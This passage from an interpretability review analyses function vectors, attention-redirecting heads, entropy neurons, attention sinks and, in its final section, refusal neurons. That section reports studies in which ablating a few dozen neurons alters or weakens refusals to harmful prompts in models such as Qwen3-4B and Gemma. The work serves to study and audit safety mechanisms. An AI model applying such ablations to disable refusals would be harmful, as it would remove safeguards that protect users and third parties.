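A fair test has to apply the lens while the vector is steering the model. Nadaf also did this, and for capitals on the base Llama model the highest reading at any later layer was 0.078. Taken at face value, this is impossible, because if the model were about to write the capital in 88% of cases, the capital's first token would be in the top ten at the last layer at least that often.

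The most likely explanation is that steering and the lens were scored differently. Nadaf counts steering as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the next five generated tokens, but the lens score counts only one form of the answer's first token, at one position. A model that begins with a line break or "the city of" before naming the capital would count as a steering success but fail the lens score. So would a model that writes "Paris" without the leading space included in the scored token. The steering and lens experiments may also have used different layers or strengths. Billa's results are another reason for suspicion, because in the same Llama model the lens ranked the right country first for 68% of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of".

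Scoring is an even bigger problem for the first-letter task, which has the largest gap in the study (0.960 for steering and 0.047 for the lens, on the instruction-tuned Llama). An answer counts as right if the letter occurs anywhere in three generated tokens, so a model that just repeated the word would pass. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, steering averaged 0.748 on this task, but five examples in the prompt gave only 0.15. A vector made from examples should not normally beat the examples by so much, which suggests that the score measures something other than performance on the task.

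The steering figures also come from the best layer and strength. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports the same kind of maximum, which is reasonable for showing that a vector can work at all. But the 0.880 for capitals also comes from the best of eight templates, and the average is 0.665.

This choice affects the count of cases. Nadaf defines steering as successful when the average over templates exceeds 10%, but the published counts match the best template instead. If we use the averages from the paper's appendix and leave the lens scores as they are, six cases move:

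| | Published count | Count using average steering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable and decodable | 58 | 53 |
| Steerable only | 10 | 9 |
| Decodable only | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

Much of the asymmetry disappears. Three of the eight decodable-only cases mean little because they come from a sentiment-reversal task, where the lens only has to choose between positive and negative. Even without them, five against nine is a much weaker contrast than three against ten. Steering also doesn't always do at least as well as the lens, contrary to Nadaf's claim. For Spanish translation on the base Mistral model, the lens scored 1.00 and the best steering result was 0.92.

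Billa reports a seemingly opposite finding that, across 24 sets of prompts, steering worked better where the lens decoded the answer more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. However, each of those vectors is the difference between prompts with one particular answer and prompts with other answers, so it pushes the model towards that one answer. It makes sense that this works best when the model's state lines up with the output tokens. A function vector has to work for many answers, and later layers can supply the right one.

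### Stronger decoders

Nadaf also tried to recover the answers with a restricted version of the tuned lens, which rescales each coordinate of the stream and adds a constant:

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b

Here ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. This lens closed only one of 14 gaps between steering and decoding (this part of the paper counts 14 cases, not ten). The restriction makes the failure less informative, because the full tuned lens can combine coordinates and might succeed where this one fails. Nadaf argues instead that the restriction makes the failure more informative.

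A small neural network trained as a probe did better, closing five of the ten gaps. It learned to predict the answer from the unsteered activations, and Nadaf tested it on words outside its training data. A flexible probe can score well just by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf also trained a control for each probe, following a method from Hewitt and Liang. The control was an identical probe trained on the same activations, but with a random answer from the task's list assigned to each input. A result counted only if the real probe beat the control by at least 5 percentage points.

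On the task of naming an object's colour, the real probes had the right colour in their top ten 82–88% of the time. Without the controls, this would have looked like a success on all six models, but the controls scored 88–99%. The task has only about eight colours, so ten guesses can cover nearly all of them without any information about the object.

Because of the same ceiling, the test could not have detected colour information even if it was there. Three of the five cases that Nadaf calls invisible to every decoder are colour cases. The probe also missed answers that the simple lens could decode. For capitals on the base Gemma model, the lens scored 0.933 and the probe scored zero, probably because each country has a different capital, so the correct answers in the test had never appeared as answers in the probe's training. The probe's failures are therefore weak evidence that an answer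 is absent.

The five successes show that a probe can find information that the logit lens misses. In the clearest case, the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe scored 0.912, the control 0.346 and the lens 0.081. But Nadaf did not intervene on what the probe found, so we do not know whether the function vector's effect depends on it. The results also do not show that the information is stored nonlinearly, because Nadaf did not compare the probe with an unrestricted linear one.

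### Mistral and the other models

Steering changed the lens readings much more in Mistral than in the other two families. On the colour task in the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector raised the lens's accuracy from 0.012 to 0.918. This was one of the ten cases counted as steerable but not decodable, yet the lens could decode the answer once the model was steered towards giving it. Accuracy on the synonym task, another of the ten, rose by 0.614. In Llama and Gemma, the lens readings barely changed on the tasks in this group.

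Nadaf suggests that Mistral's vectors lead it to write the answer in directions that the unembedding reads, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers route information, perhaps through attention. Two results do not fit this division well. Steering changed the lens reading for capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral by only 0.078, and across all 12 tasks in the base Llama model, tasks with larger changes in the lens reading tended to have higher steering accuracy (correlation 0.84). The three families also split text into tokens differently, so a mismatch in the expected form of the answer could affect some of them more than others.

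A better experiment would choose the layer and strength on separate inputs, then apply the lens to the steered model at every position of its reply, counting any form of the answer's first token as a match. The last-layer readings should then agree with what the model writes. If the lens still didn't find the answer at earlier layers, that would be evidence about when the answer becomes readable. It could not show that the answer never becomes readable, because the model has to turn its final state into the words of its reply.

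### What it would mean to encode an instruction

Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode "computational instructions". Similarly, *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes such a vector as holding the notion of "finding the antonym" rather than particular pairs of words. The best support for this view is that the vectors produce different answers for different inputs and need the later layers to work.

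These vectors can also override the examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of turning verbs into the past tense, but patched in the activation for turning them into "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

The unreadable projections are only weak evidence that these vectors set a task, because a random vector also projects to fragments without setting any task.

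It is also unclear how abstract the instruction is. In the base Llama model, Nadaf's antonym vectors worked as well on other templates as on their own (0.744 and 0.738), but all the templates were short requests in English or code-like notation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the format more widely and found that vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to vectors for the same task from multiple-choice prompts.

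They then steered Llama 3.1 70B towards the opposite of "salty", in a prompt where it would otherwise have translated the word into French. The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples promoted "dou", the start of the French "doux", and the one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. Each vector evidently carried the language or layout of its examples along with the task. Opiełka and colleagues also found a largely separate set of heads whose outputs represent the task more consistently across formats, but these steered the model less strongly when the formats matched.

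*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts working vectors from written instructions and finds that they rely on partly different heads than vectors extracted from examples. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks when the prompt contained no examples.

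A positive account of the instruction would have to identify its parts and show that they can be changed separately. For instance, replacing the part that sets the language should turn "sweet" into "doux" without affecting the choice of an antonym. Todd and colleagues took a step in this direction with lists of countries. They built a vector for "give the capital of the last country" from three others:

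last capital = last item + first capital − first item

The combined vector gave the right answer 60% of the time in GPT-J, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the whole task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word of a list into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and the direct one 16%.

The account would also have to show which later components read the vector and what they do with it. If certain heads respond to the antonym vector by looking up opposites, then blocking that response should stop the vector from producing antonyms, and inducing it directly should produce antonyms without the vector. The same heads should matter when the model learns the task from ordinary examples. Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the model forms or uses its task vectors.

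We can understand what a function vector does without knowing how later layers use it. Suppose we say that a vector makes the model give the opposite of the word in the prompt. We can test this description on new words, whatever tokens the vector projects to. The description lets us predict what the model will write, but it doesn't explain how the later layers find the opposite.

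## Components that act through attention or normalisation

Researchers have traced how the rest of the model uses the output of a few kinds of component, but they still haven't done this for function vectors. Some attention heads change where later heads attend. Some neurons lower the model's confidence, and some early layers write a large vector that idle heads can attend to harmlessly. None of these functions is to promote particular words, so a vocabulary projection is unlikely to show them.

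### Changing where a later head attends

At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. To score the current position and each earlier one, the head takes the dot product of the current query with that position's key. A softmax turns these scores into weights, which the head uses to average the values. A head in an earlier layer can therefore influence one in a later layer by changing its values, which affects what it copies, or by changing its queries or keys, which affects where it copies from.

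Suppose a head gives "Mary" and "John" a score of 2 each, so each name gets half of the head's attention. If an earlier head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers John's score to 0, John's share falls to 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, and the later head mostly copies "Mary". The added vector does not need to raise the logit of "Mary" directly.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads that work this way in GPT-2-small. When a sentence starts with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the name mover heads attend to "Mary". To find out what directs them there, the researchers used path patching, which changes a head's output along one route only. They took each head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let it affect only the name movers' queries. Patching any one of four heads in layers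 7 and 8 significantly reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

The researchers also used path patching to find heads that affect the logits directly. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect, and the S-inhibition heads were not among them.

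The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and write two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other giving the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by taking the four heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Replacing every name with a random one keeps the position signal but removes the information about which name to avoid. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" for each combination.

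| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to 2.31p + 0.99n, with an average error of about 7% of the original lead. Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal. Reversing both makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models, treats the two signals as variables that a good method should find.

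A vocabulary projection might pick up the name signal, but no token stands for "the first of the two names". In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) showed this more precisely by locating the position signal in the weights. They split each head's output matrix into 64 parts, each writing along one fixed direction, and measured how strongly each part feeds into a name mover's queries. In each S-inhibition head, one or two parts stood out. They then replaced a head's output with a multiple of one such direction. Moving the multiple one way made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the name mover avoid the second, whatever the names were. The direction does not depend on the names, so its top tokens cannot reveal them.

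These directions came from the weights rather than from training on the answer, so Makelov and colleagues' objection to trained directions applies less to them. Patching them between similar sentences removed 97.5% of the right name's lead but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases.

Later studies found similar pointers in other tasks. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studies stories in which characters put drinks in containers. The model uses markers of order in the story to link each character and object to a drink, and swapping these markers changes its answer from "coffee" to "beer", as the explanation predicts. But *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that position explains how models retrieve linked items only when there are two or three groups of them. With more groups, the explanation requires two further mechanisms, one of which finds the group using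 the word in the question.

### Lowering confidence without favouring a word

The final normalisation divides the whole stream by its size, which gives a model another way to change its output without promoting any token. Suppose the stream has length 1 and the two leading tokens get logits of 2 and 1. If we ignore all other tokens, the first has a probability of 73%. A neuron now adds a vector of length √3, perpendicular to the stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The stream's length doubles, because 1² + (√3)² = 2², so normalisation halves the part of the stream that determines the logits. The logits become 1 and 0.5, and the leading token's probability falls to 62%.

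*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named such neurons "entropy neurons" because they seemed to control the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Later that year, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how these neurons act in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They searched the last layer of GPT-2-small for neurons with long output vectors and nearly flat vocabulary projections. They measured flatness by the variance, across tokens, of the cosine between a neuron's output vector and the token's row in the unembedding. A perfectly flat projection adds the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels out.

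Six neurons in GPT-2-small have unusually long output vectors. Training penalises large weights, so it would probably have shrunk these vectors if they did nothing. To see where the vectors point, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This divides the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the unembedding stretches each one. About a dozen of the 768 factors are close to zero, and the six neurons write almost entirely along the corresponding directions.

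The researchers then tested whether the neurons act through normalisation. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss in two ways:

total effect = average |change in loss when normalisation responds as usual|
direct effect = average |change in loss when the divisor keeps its original value|

If a neuron works by promoting tokens, fixing the divisor should make little difference. Across 25,600 tokens of web text, the total effect and the direct effect did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The study found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B and in models from the Pythia, Phi and Gemma families, though the strength of the effect varied.

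*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* also shows that one of these neurons slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a large loss when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model strongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from this mistake. The same neuron becomes more active when the text repeats itself, which makes the next token easy to predict. Holding its activation at its average from before the repetition reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming too certain. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition lowered the neuron's activation.

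A year later, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this explanation by replacing the varying divisor in every normalisation layer of the GPT-2 models with a constant, then briefly training the models to recover their performance. If entropy neurons act by changing the divisor, ablating them should no longer affect the loss. Ablating each of the three strongest ones raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the altered model. The altered model was also overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing these neurons' effect may explain only part of that drop, because the model also had to adapt to the new normalisation in other ways.

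The same study shows that normalisation can distort ordinary vocabulary projections. When researchers project a head's output, they usually keep the normalisation divisor fixed. In GPT-2-small, the resulting estimates of the heads' direct effects on the correct token's logit were wrong by 49% of the average effect.

More recent work shows that a direction the unembedding barely stretches can still have a substantial direct effect on the prediction. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) examined ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the part of the final residual stream in the 5% least-stretched directions with its average, keeping the normalisation divisor fixed. The logits changed less than under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average.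 This is possible because most logits belong to tokens with negligible probability. If "cup" and "glass" are about equally likely, a small change in the difference between their logits can determine which is more likely.

The result does not undermine the explanation of entropy neurons, because Stolfo and colleagues measured the direct effect instead of inferring it from the singular values. But it means that showing a neuron writes in weakly read directions is not enough to identify it as an entropy neuron, because it might instead affect which of the leading candidates the model predicts.

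*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in chat models and the base models they come from. It concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two often differ in confidence. However, this comparison covers the neurons' output weights, so the same neurons could still be more active in one model than in the other.

### Giving idle heads somewhere to attend

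A head's attention weights must sum to one even if nothing in the text is relevant to it. In many models, such heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is called an attention sink. The sink needs a key that attracts attention and a value that barely changes the prediction. The same happens with random strings of tokens, so the sink does not depend on what the text means.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) traced the mechanism in Meta's Llama 2 models. It sorted the residual stream's directions by how strongly the unembedding reads them and called the weakest 5% "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the neurons of an early layer write a very large, almost entirely dark vector into the first token's stream, where it stays until the last few layers erase it.

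Cancedda then removed the dark part of the stream after individual layers, and the loss rose sharply. In one test, Cancedda gave the model a prompt about flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska and filtered out a tenth of the directions, including the dark ones, after the layer that writes the sink. The model produced strings such as "the 15, the 16, the 15". Removing the same number of random directions also made it repeat itself, though in grammatical sentences. When Cancedda removed a tenth but spared the dark directions, the model wrote normally about grizzly bears. The repetition may occur because heads with no sink copy too much from earlier tokens.

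To check that the damage came from the sink, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of the stream between texts instead of removing them. The first token is the same in every text, so swapping leaves the sink intact and disturbs only the other tokens. The sharp rise in loss disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda filtered the first token alone. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the dark ones, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda concluded that dark directions mainly support the sink, having expected them to carry information over long distances.

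Work on newer models confirms the first part of this account. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) identified the same early layers in Llama 2 7B and 13B, and a similar pattern in Llama 3 and several Qwen models. One or two early layers write extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token's stream, and late layers cancel them. This makes a dependable sink because of normalisation. Dividing the vectors (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −4, 1) by their lengths turns both into almost exactly (1, 0, 0), so later heads compute nearly the same key from either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing only what the neurons of these early layers added to the first token eliminated the sinks in several models.

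The damage in Cancedda's experiments shows that Llama 2 relies on the large vector, but not every language model needs it. Sun and colleagues found that a different normalisation design can prevent the extreme values while keeping the sinks, and that a model can do without either one and predict text just as well. In the GPT-2 models with a constant divisor, the first token's stream is no longer unusually long, yet the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on it fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that models which fill in masked text over several rounds lose little when their sinks are blocked.

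### Dark directions at other tokens

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) revise the second part of Cancedda's account. They disturbed the dark 5% at every token except the first in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a control, they disturbed enough moderately read directions to worsen the prediction of ordinary text by the same amount.

In one experiment, the models read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. They can normally copy the repeated tokens almost perfectly. Swapping the dark parts between sequences, four layers at a time, reduced Qwen's copying accuracy by up to 95%, while the control left it largely intact. Llama's accuracy fell less, but still more than under the control.

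Another experiment compared answers that depend on a supplied passage with answers that depend on memory. Each passage contained a false statement, and the researchers counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the true one. They shuffled the dark parts among positions in layers 20 to 23.

| | Unchanged | Control | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
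| Qwen: prefers the passage's answer | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen: facts about cities from memory | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama: prefers the passage's answer | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama: facts about cities from memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strengthening the dark part made both models rely more on the passage, and weakening it made them rely less, though in Llama the benefit peaked at a low strength and then declined. The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Cancedda measured the average loss on ordinary text, which Kuleshova and colleagues also found hardly changed in most layers. This average can hide worse predictions of the few tokens that depend on retrieving something from the context.

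"Supports the use of context" is a much less specific role than "tells the name movers to avoid the first name". It covers 205 directions in these models without identifying what any one of them carries. It is still a partial explanation, because it correctly predicts which tasks the models will do worse on and which way their answers will shift.

### Testing a role on new cases

A proposed role, like a list of top tokens, should predict the results of new experiments. If GPT-2 finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then ranked "John", the wrong name, above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this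 test without knowing about the heads.

Merullo and colleagues made a prediction that does depend on the heads. They gave the model a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. They set the position signals of three S-inhibition heads to values that should direct the name mover to the right object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and with eight it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. This shows that the signals work as pointers in a task with no people's names in it, though it isn't a way to build a better model, because the researchers had to know where the answer was to choose the values. The ranges of values for different positions became small and broken up at around nine or ten objects, which may be why the model does poorly on long lists.

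The S-inhibition heads can therefore be understood, even though a vocabulary projection cannot show their position signal. The same is true of entropy neurons and the dark vector at the first token. Knowing their roles made it possible to predict correctly that entropy neurons would stop mattering once the divisor was constant, and to predict which filters of the dark vector would leave the model's writing intact.

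To find these roles, Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit backwards from the logits, one group of heads at a time, and designed separate experiments for each group. They identified 26 heads in seven groups, for one kind of sentence in a small model. A search for gaps still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original lead. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Merullo and colleagues needed much less searching because they started from this circuit. However, their method cannot measure how a head feeds into later queries and keys in models that encode position by rotating those vectors, as Llama does.

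Entropy neurons were much easier to find, since a formula applied to the weights picks out the candidates, but explaining them took longer. Two earlier groups had noticed the neurons, and one suggested that they just add a constant to the residual stream. Cancedda's study needed more computing. Each map of how filtering affected the loss took up to four hours on a server with as many as eight graphics processors.

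AI agents could take over some of this work, but a well-known circuit is a poor test of whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's older model GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 name circuit by referring to published work. The answer gets most of the outline right, but it wrongly describes the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the repeated name's logit. A researcher could test this description by holding the name movers' attention weights fixed and ablating the S-inhibition heads. The repeated name's logit should rise if GPT-5 is right, but hardly change if the heads work by redirecting attention.

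## Refusal as a test case

Researchers explained the name circuit and the entropy neurons using tasks where a wrong explanation does no harm. An auditor has to judge components that matter for safety, such as those that help a model refuse harmful requests. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can word a refusal, and that first step need not favour particular tokens. The components involved may therefore have meaningless vocabulary projections, even though chat models tend to refuse with the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

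### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for individual neurons behind refusal. All three work at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They measured refusal at the first token of the reply:

F = average logit of refusing openings − average logit of complying openings

The refusing openings include "I" and "Sorry", and the complying openings include "Sure" and "Here". In unaltered models from three families, the sign of F matched whether the model then refused or complied for 94–100% of harmful prompts.

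To rank the neurons, they ran each prompt twice, once as written and once with a small change that alters the model's reaction to it. Each neuron then gets a score:

score = c × Δa
c = v · (average row of refusing openings − average row of complying openings)

Here v is the neuron's output vector, Δa is the change in its activation between the two runs, and the rows come from the unembedding matrix. So c is a vocabulary projection that compares only two small sets of words.

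Qwen3-4B has 350,208 neurons. Liu and colleagues used 16 harmful prompts to pick the fifty with the largest scores, nearly all of which are in the last fifth of the network. Zeroing these fifty lowered F by 64%, while zeroing fifty random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 prompts not used in the selection, F fell by 56.6%. When they copied the fifty activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones, the model refused all six. This is strong evidence that the neurons matter for F.

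Even so, a quick look at the neurons' token lists could mislead. For 28 of the fifty neurons, c is negative, so the output vector favours the complying openings, yet the paper counts these neurons as supporting refusal. They could support it if their activations are negative on harmful prompts. The top of each list would then show tokens that the neuron suppresses, as with the "John" neuron in Llama.

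### What changes when the neurons are gone

Liu and colleagues then ablated the fifty neurons and read the model's replies to 520 harmful prompts. About 80% of the replies changed form, mostly in one of these ways:

| Reply after ablation | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| A warning about the harm instead of the refusal formula | 296 (57%) |
| An unclear or hedged reply | 96 (18%) |
| Compliance, with a disclaimer | 3 (0.6%) |

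A typical reply to a request about hacking lost its opening, "I'm unable to assist with that request", and became a statement that hacking is illegal and has serious legal consequences. Seven answers about suicide became firmer, changing from "I am unable to" to "I cannot". The paper concludes that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses.

The 96 unclear replies make the second half of that conclusion less certain. Some began an article or a story on the harmful topic before changing course, and the paper calls this category more concerning than the warnings. Counting every unclear reply as a failure to refuse would raise the failure rate from 0.6% to 19%.

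A smaller test in the same paper appears to contradict the large one. The unaltered model refused 14 of the 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues had used to find the neurons. After ablating the fifty neurons, they counted 12 of those 14 refusals (86%) as changed to compliance. They do not explain why this figure is so much higher than 0.6%.

"Compliance" probably means different things in the two tests. The smaller test seems to have only two categories, so a warning without the refusal formula may count as compliance. If so, its 86% corresponds to the 80% of replies that changed form in the large test, and the results agree. The smaller test also stopped each reply after 60 tokens, which may be too early to tell whether a hedged answer would go on to comply. It is less likely that the ablation worked better on the prompts used for selection, because F fell nearly as much on new prompts. Settling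 this would require classifying the 12 replies by the large test's rules.

The smaller test also casts doubt on whether F measures refusal in an altered model. Ablation lowered F by 49%, but F remained positive on average, so the model should still refuse under the paper's rule. Either the 12 replies were refusals in another form, or F no longer predicted the model's behaviour after ablation.

A related experiment shows that a reply's first words can contradict the rest of it. Liu and colleagues used the same method to find neurons that help a model correct a user's false claim. They ablated ten of these neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, and asked it to confirm that London is the capital of France. It began with "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. A score based on the first token would count this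 reply as agreement, although the model could still give the right answer.

### What the ranking leaves out

The way Liu and colleagues chose the fifty neurons partly explains why those neurons control wording. A neuron can score highly only if its output vector projects onto the opening words. A neuron that detected a dangerous request but acted only through later layers, like component B in the toy model, would have a c close to zero and rank near the bottom, however much its activation changed.

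The experiment shows that some neurons control how a refusal begins, but not that such neurons make up most of the refusal mechanism. The paper reports that warnings about harm survived the ablation of 500 neurons. It suggests that these warnings come from knowledge carried by attention and the residual stream, which the method does not examine.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out the last fifth of the layers when choosing where to intervene on refusal in Qwen3 models, because a direction found there might act only on refusal tokens. Applied to Qwen3-4B, their rule would exclude nearly all of the fifty neurons. The refusal feature they chose comes from layer 19 of 36. They found it by looking for features that were active while the model wrote a refusal, without projecting anything onto the vocabulary.

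Some evidence suggests that perturbation probing misses neurons that matter. Gradient methods estimate how a neuron affects F through all the later layers, so they can detect indirect effects. In four of the six models that Liu and colleagues compared, the fifty neurons selected by the best gradient method had a larger effect on F than the fifty selected by perturbation probing. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ablating the gradient method's neurons lowered F by 43%, compared with 30% for perturbation probing's neurons. These results are what we would expect if some important neurons act indirectly, although the methods differ in other ways too.

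Liu and colleagues compared the weights of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. All the changes above their threshold were in attention, and none were in the fifty neurons they had identified. Training seems to have changed attention so that it activates neurons that already existed. If so, the neurons are the last step of the mechanism, and the ranking doesn't score the components that training changed.

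A high score does not guarantee importance either. Liu and colleagues tried the method on eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Ablating the top fifty neurons changed the relevant score for refusal and for correcting false claims. It had no effect on the other six:

- choosing between English and Chinese
- recalling facts
- starting to reason step by step
- recognising a maths problem
- calling a tool
- writing code

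They suggest that safety training has to oppose the model's existing tendency to comply or agree, and that this concentrates control in a few neurons, whereas the six other behaviours are spread across attention. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the six other behaviours depended on neurons with little direct effect on the words.

A direction computed from vocabulary tokens can change the language a model answers in, even when ablating the top-ranked neurons does not. Ablating up to 200 of those neurons never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese. But when Liu and colleagues took the direction from common English tokens to common Chinese ones and added it to the residual stream in a middle layer, Qwen3-4B switched to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. The same intervention worked in only three of the 19 models they tried.

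### Differences between model families

The fifty-neuron result does not hold in every model. Liu and colleagues found that ablating the top fifty neurons lowered F by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B or a Gemma 4 model.

The paper explains much of this variation with a ratio that compares the last layer's contribution to F with what the stream already contains when it reaches that layer. Ablation tends to have a larger effect when this ratio is higher, and across 13 models the ratio accounts for 81% of the variance in the effect. It is a rough guide, though, since Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B had the same result (39%) with ratios of 0.62 and 0.20. For Gemma 2, the paper suggests that neurons in earlier layers carry a refusal signal, but that attention cancels it before the end.

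Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream, so c no longer measures what a neuron contributes. For such models, Liu and colleagues propose replacing c with the change in F they measure when they slightly raise and lower a neuron's activation. This change includes any effect through later layers.

A different kind of search did find refusal neurons in Gemma 4. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that accept images and text. They first looked for neurons whose activations differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests, and kept the candidate if this lowered the probability of a refusing opening significantly more than the same change to 300 control neurons.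 This search measures a neuron's whole effect on the opening words, regardless of which tokens its own output projects to.

It confirmed 48 to 130 units per model for text, including 123 in Gemma-4-31B. In the five models whose locations the paper plots, the units cluster in the middle layers, not in the last fifth. The two studies use different models and define a neuron differently, so we can't compare the numbers directly. But ablation may have done nothing in Gemma 4 only because a ranking based on projection picked the wrong neurons.

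Li and colleagues also encountered the problem of backups. After confirming a first set of units, they held it at its safe average and searched twice more. The first round yielded only 38–78% of the final set. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 units in the three rounds.

### Separating phrasing from decisions

To tell whether ablation removes a refusal or only its usual wording, Li and colleagues counted refusals in two ways. One count looks for 17 stock phrases, such as "I cannot". For the other, GPT-4o reads the whole reply and judges whether it gives substantive harmful content. A reply that contains only warnings counts as a refusal, so this judge should treat most of Qwen3-4B's altered replies as refusals. They then calculated

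ratio = fall in refusals according to the judge / fall in refusals according to the phrases

A ratio near zero means that the model stopped using its stock phrases but still refused. A ratio near one means that about as many refusals disappeared as stock phrases did.

On 472 harmful text prompts, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. The table shows four of the ten models, with results from a second set of 200 prompts called Do-Not-Answer.

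| Model | Fall by phrases (Do-Not-Answer) | Fall by judge (Do-Not-Answer) | Ratio (Do-Not-Answer) | Ratio (472 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 points | 21.0 points | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 points | 7.5 points | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5 points | 2.0 points | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 points | 8.0 points | 0.47 | 1.88 |

The units in Qwen3-VL-2B affect the decision to refuse on both sets, while those in Qwen3.5-9B mostly affect the phrasing. In Gemma-4-31B, they seem to affect only the phrasing on one set and only the decision on the other. So a model's units may control the wording only for certain requests. The 472 prompts are also unusual because Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text.

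The paper describes eight of the ten models as showing an effect on decisions, but one of the eight has a ratio of only 0.37, meaning that the fall measured by the judge was little more than a third of the fall measured by counting phrases. The ratio can exceed one because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase, and the phrase count misses the loss of such refusals. The judge is a single model whose errors could shift the ratios, but they vary widely enough to rule out a general answer. The fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B may well control only wording, but this may not be true of refusal neurons in other models.

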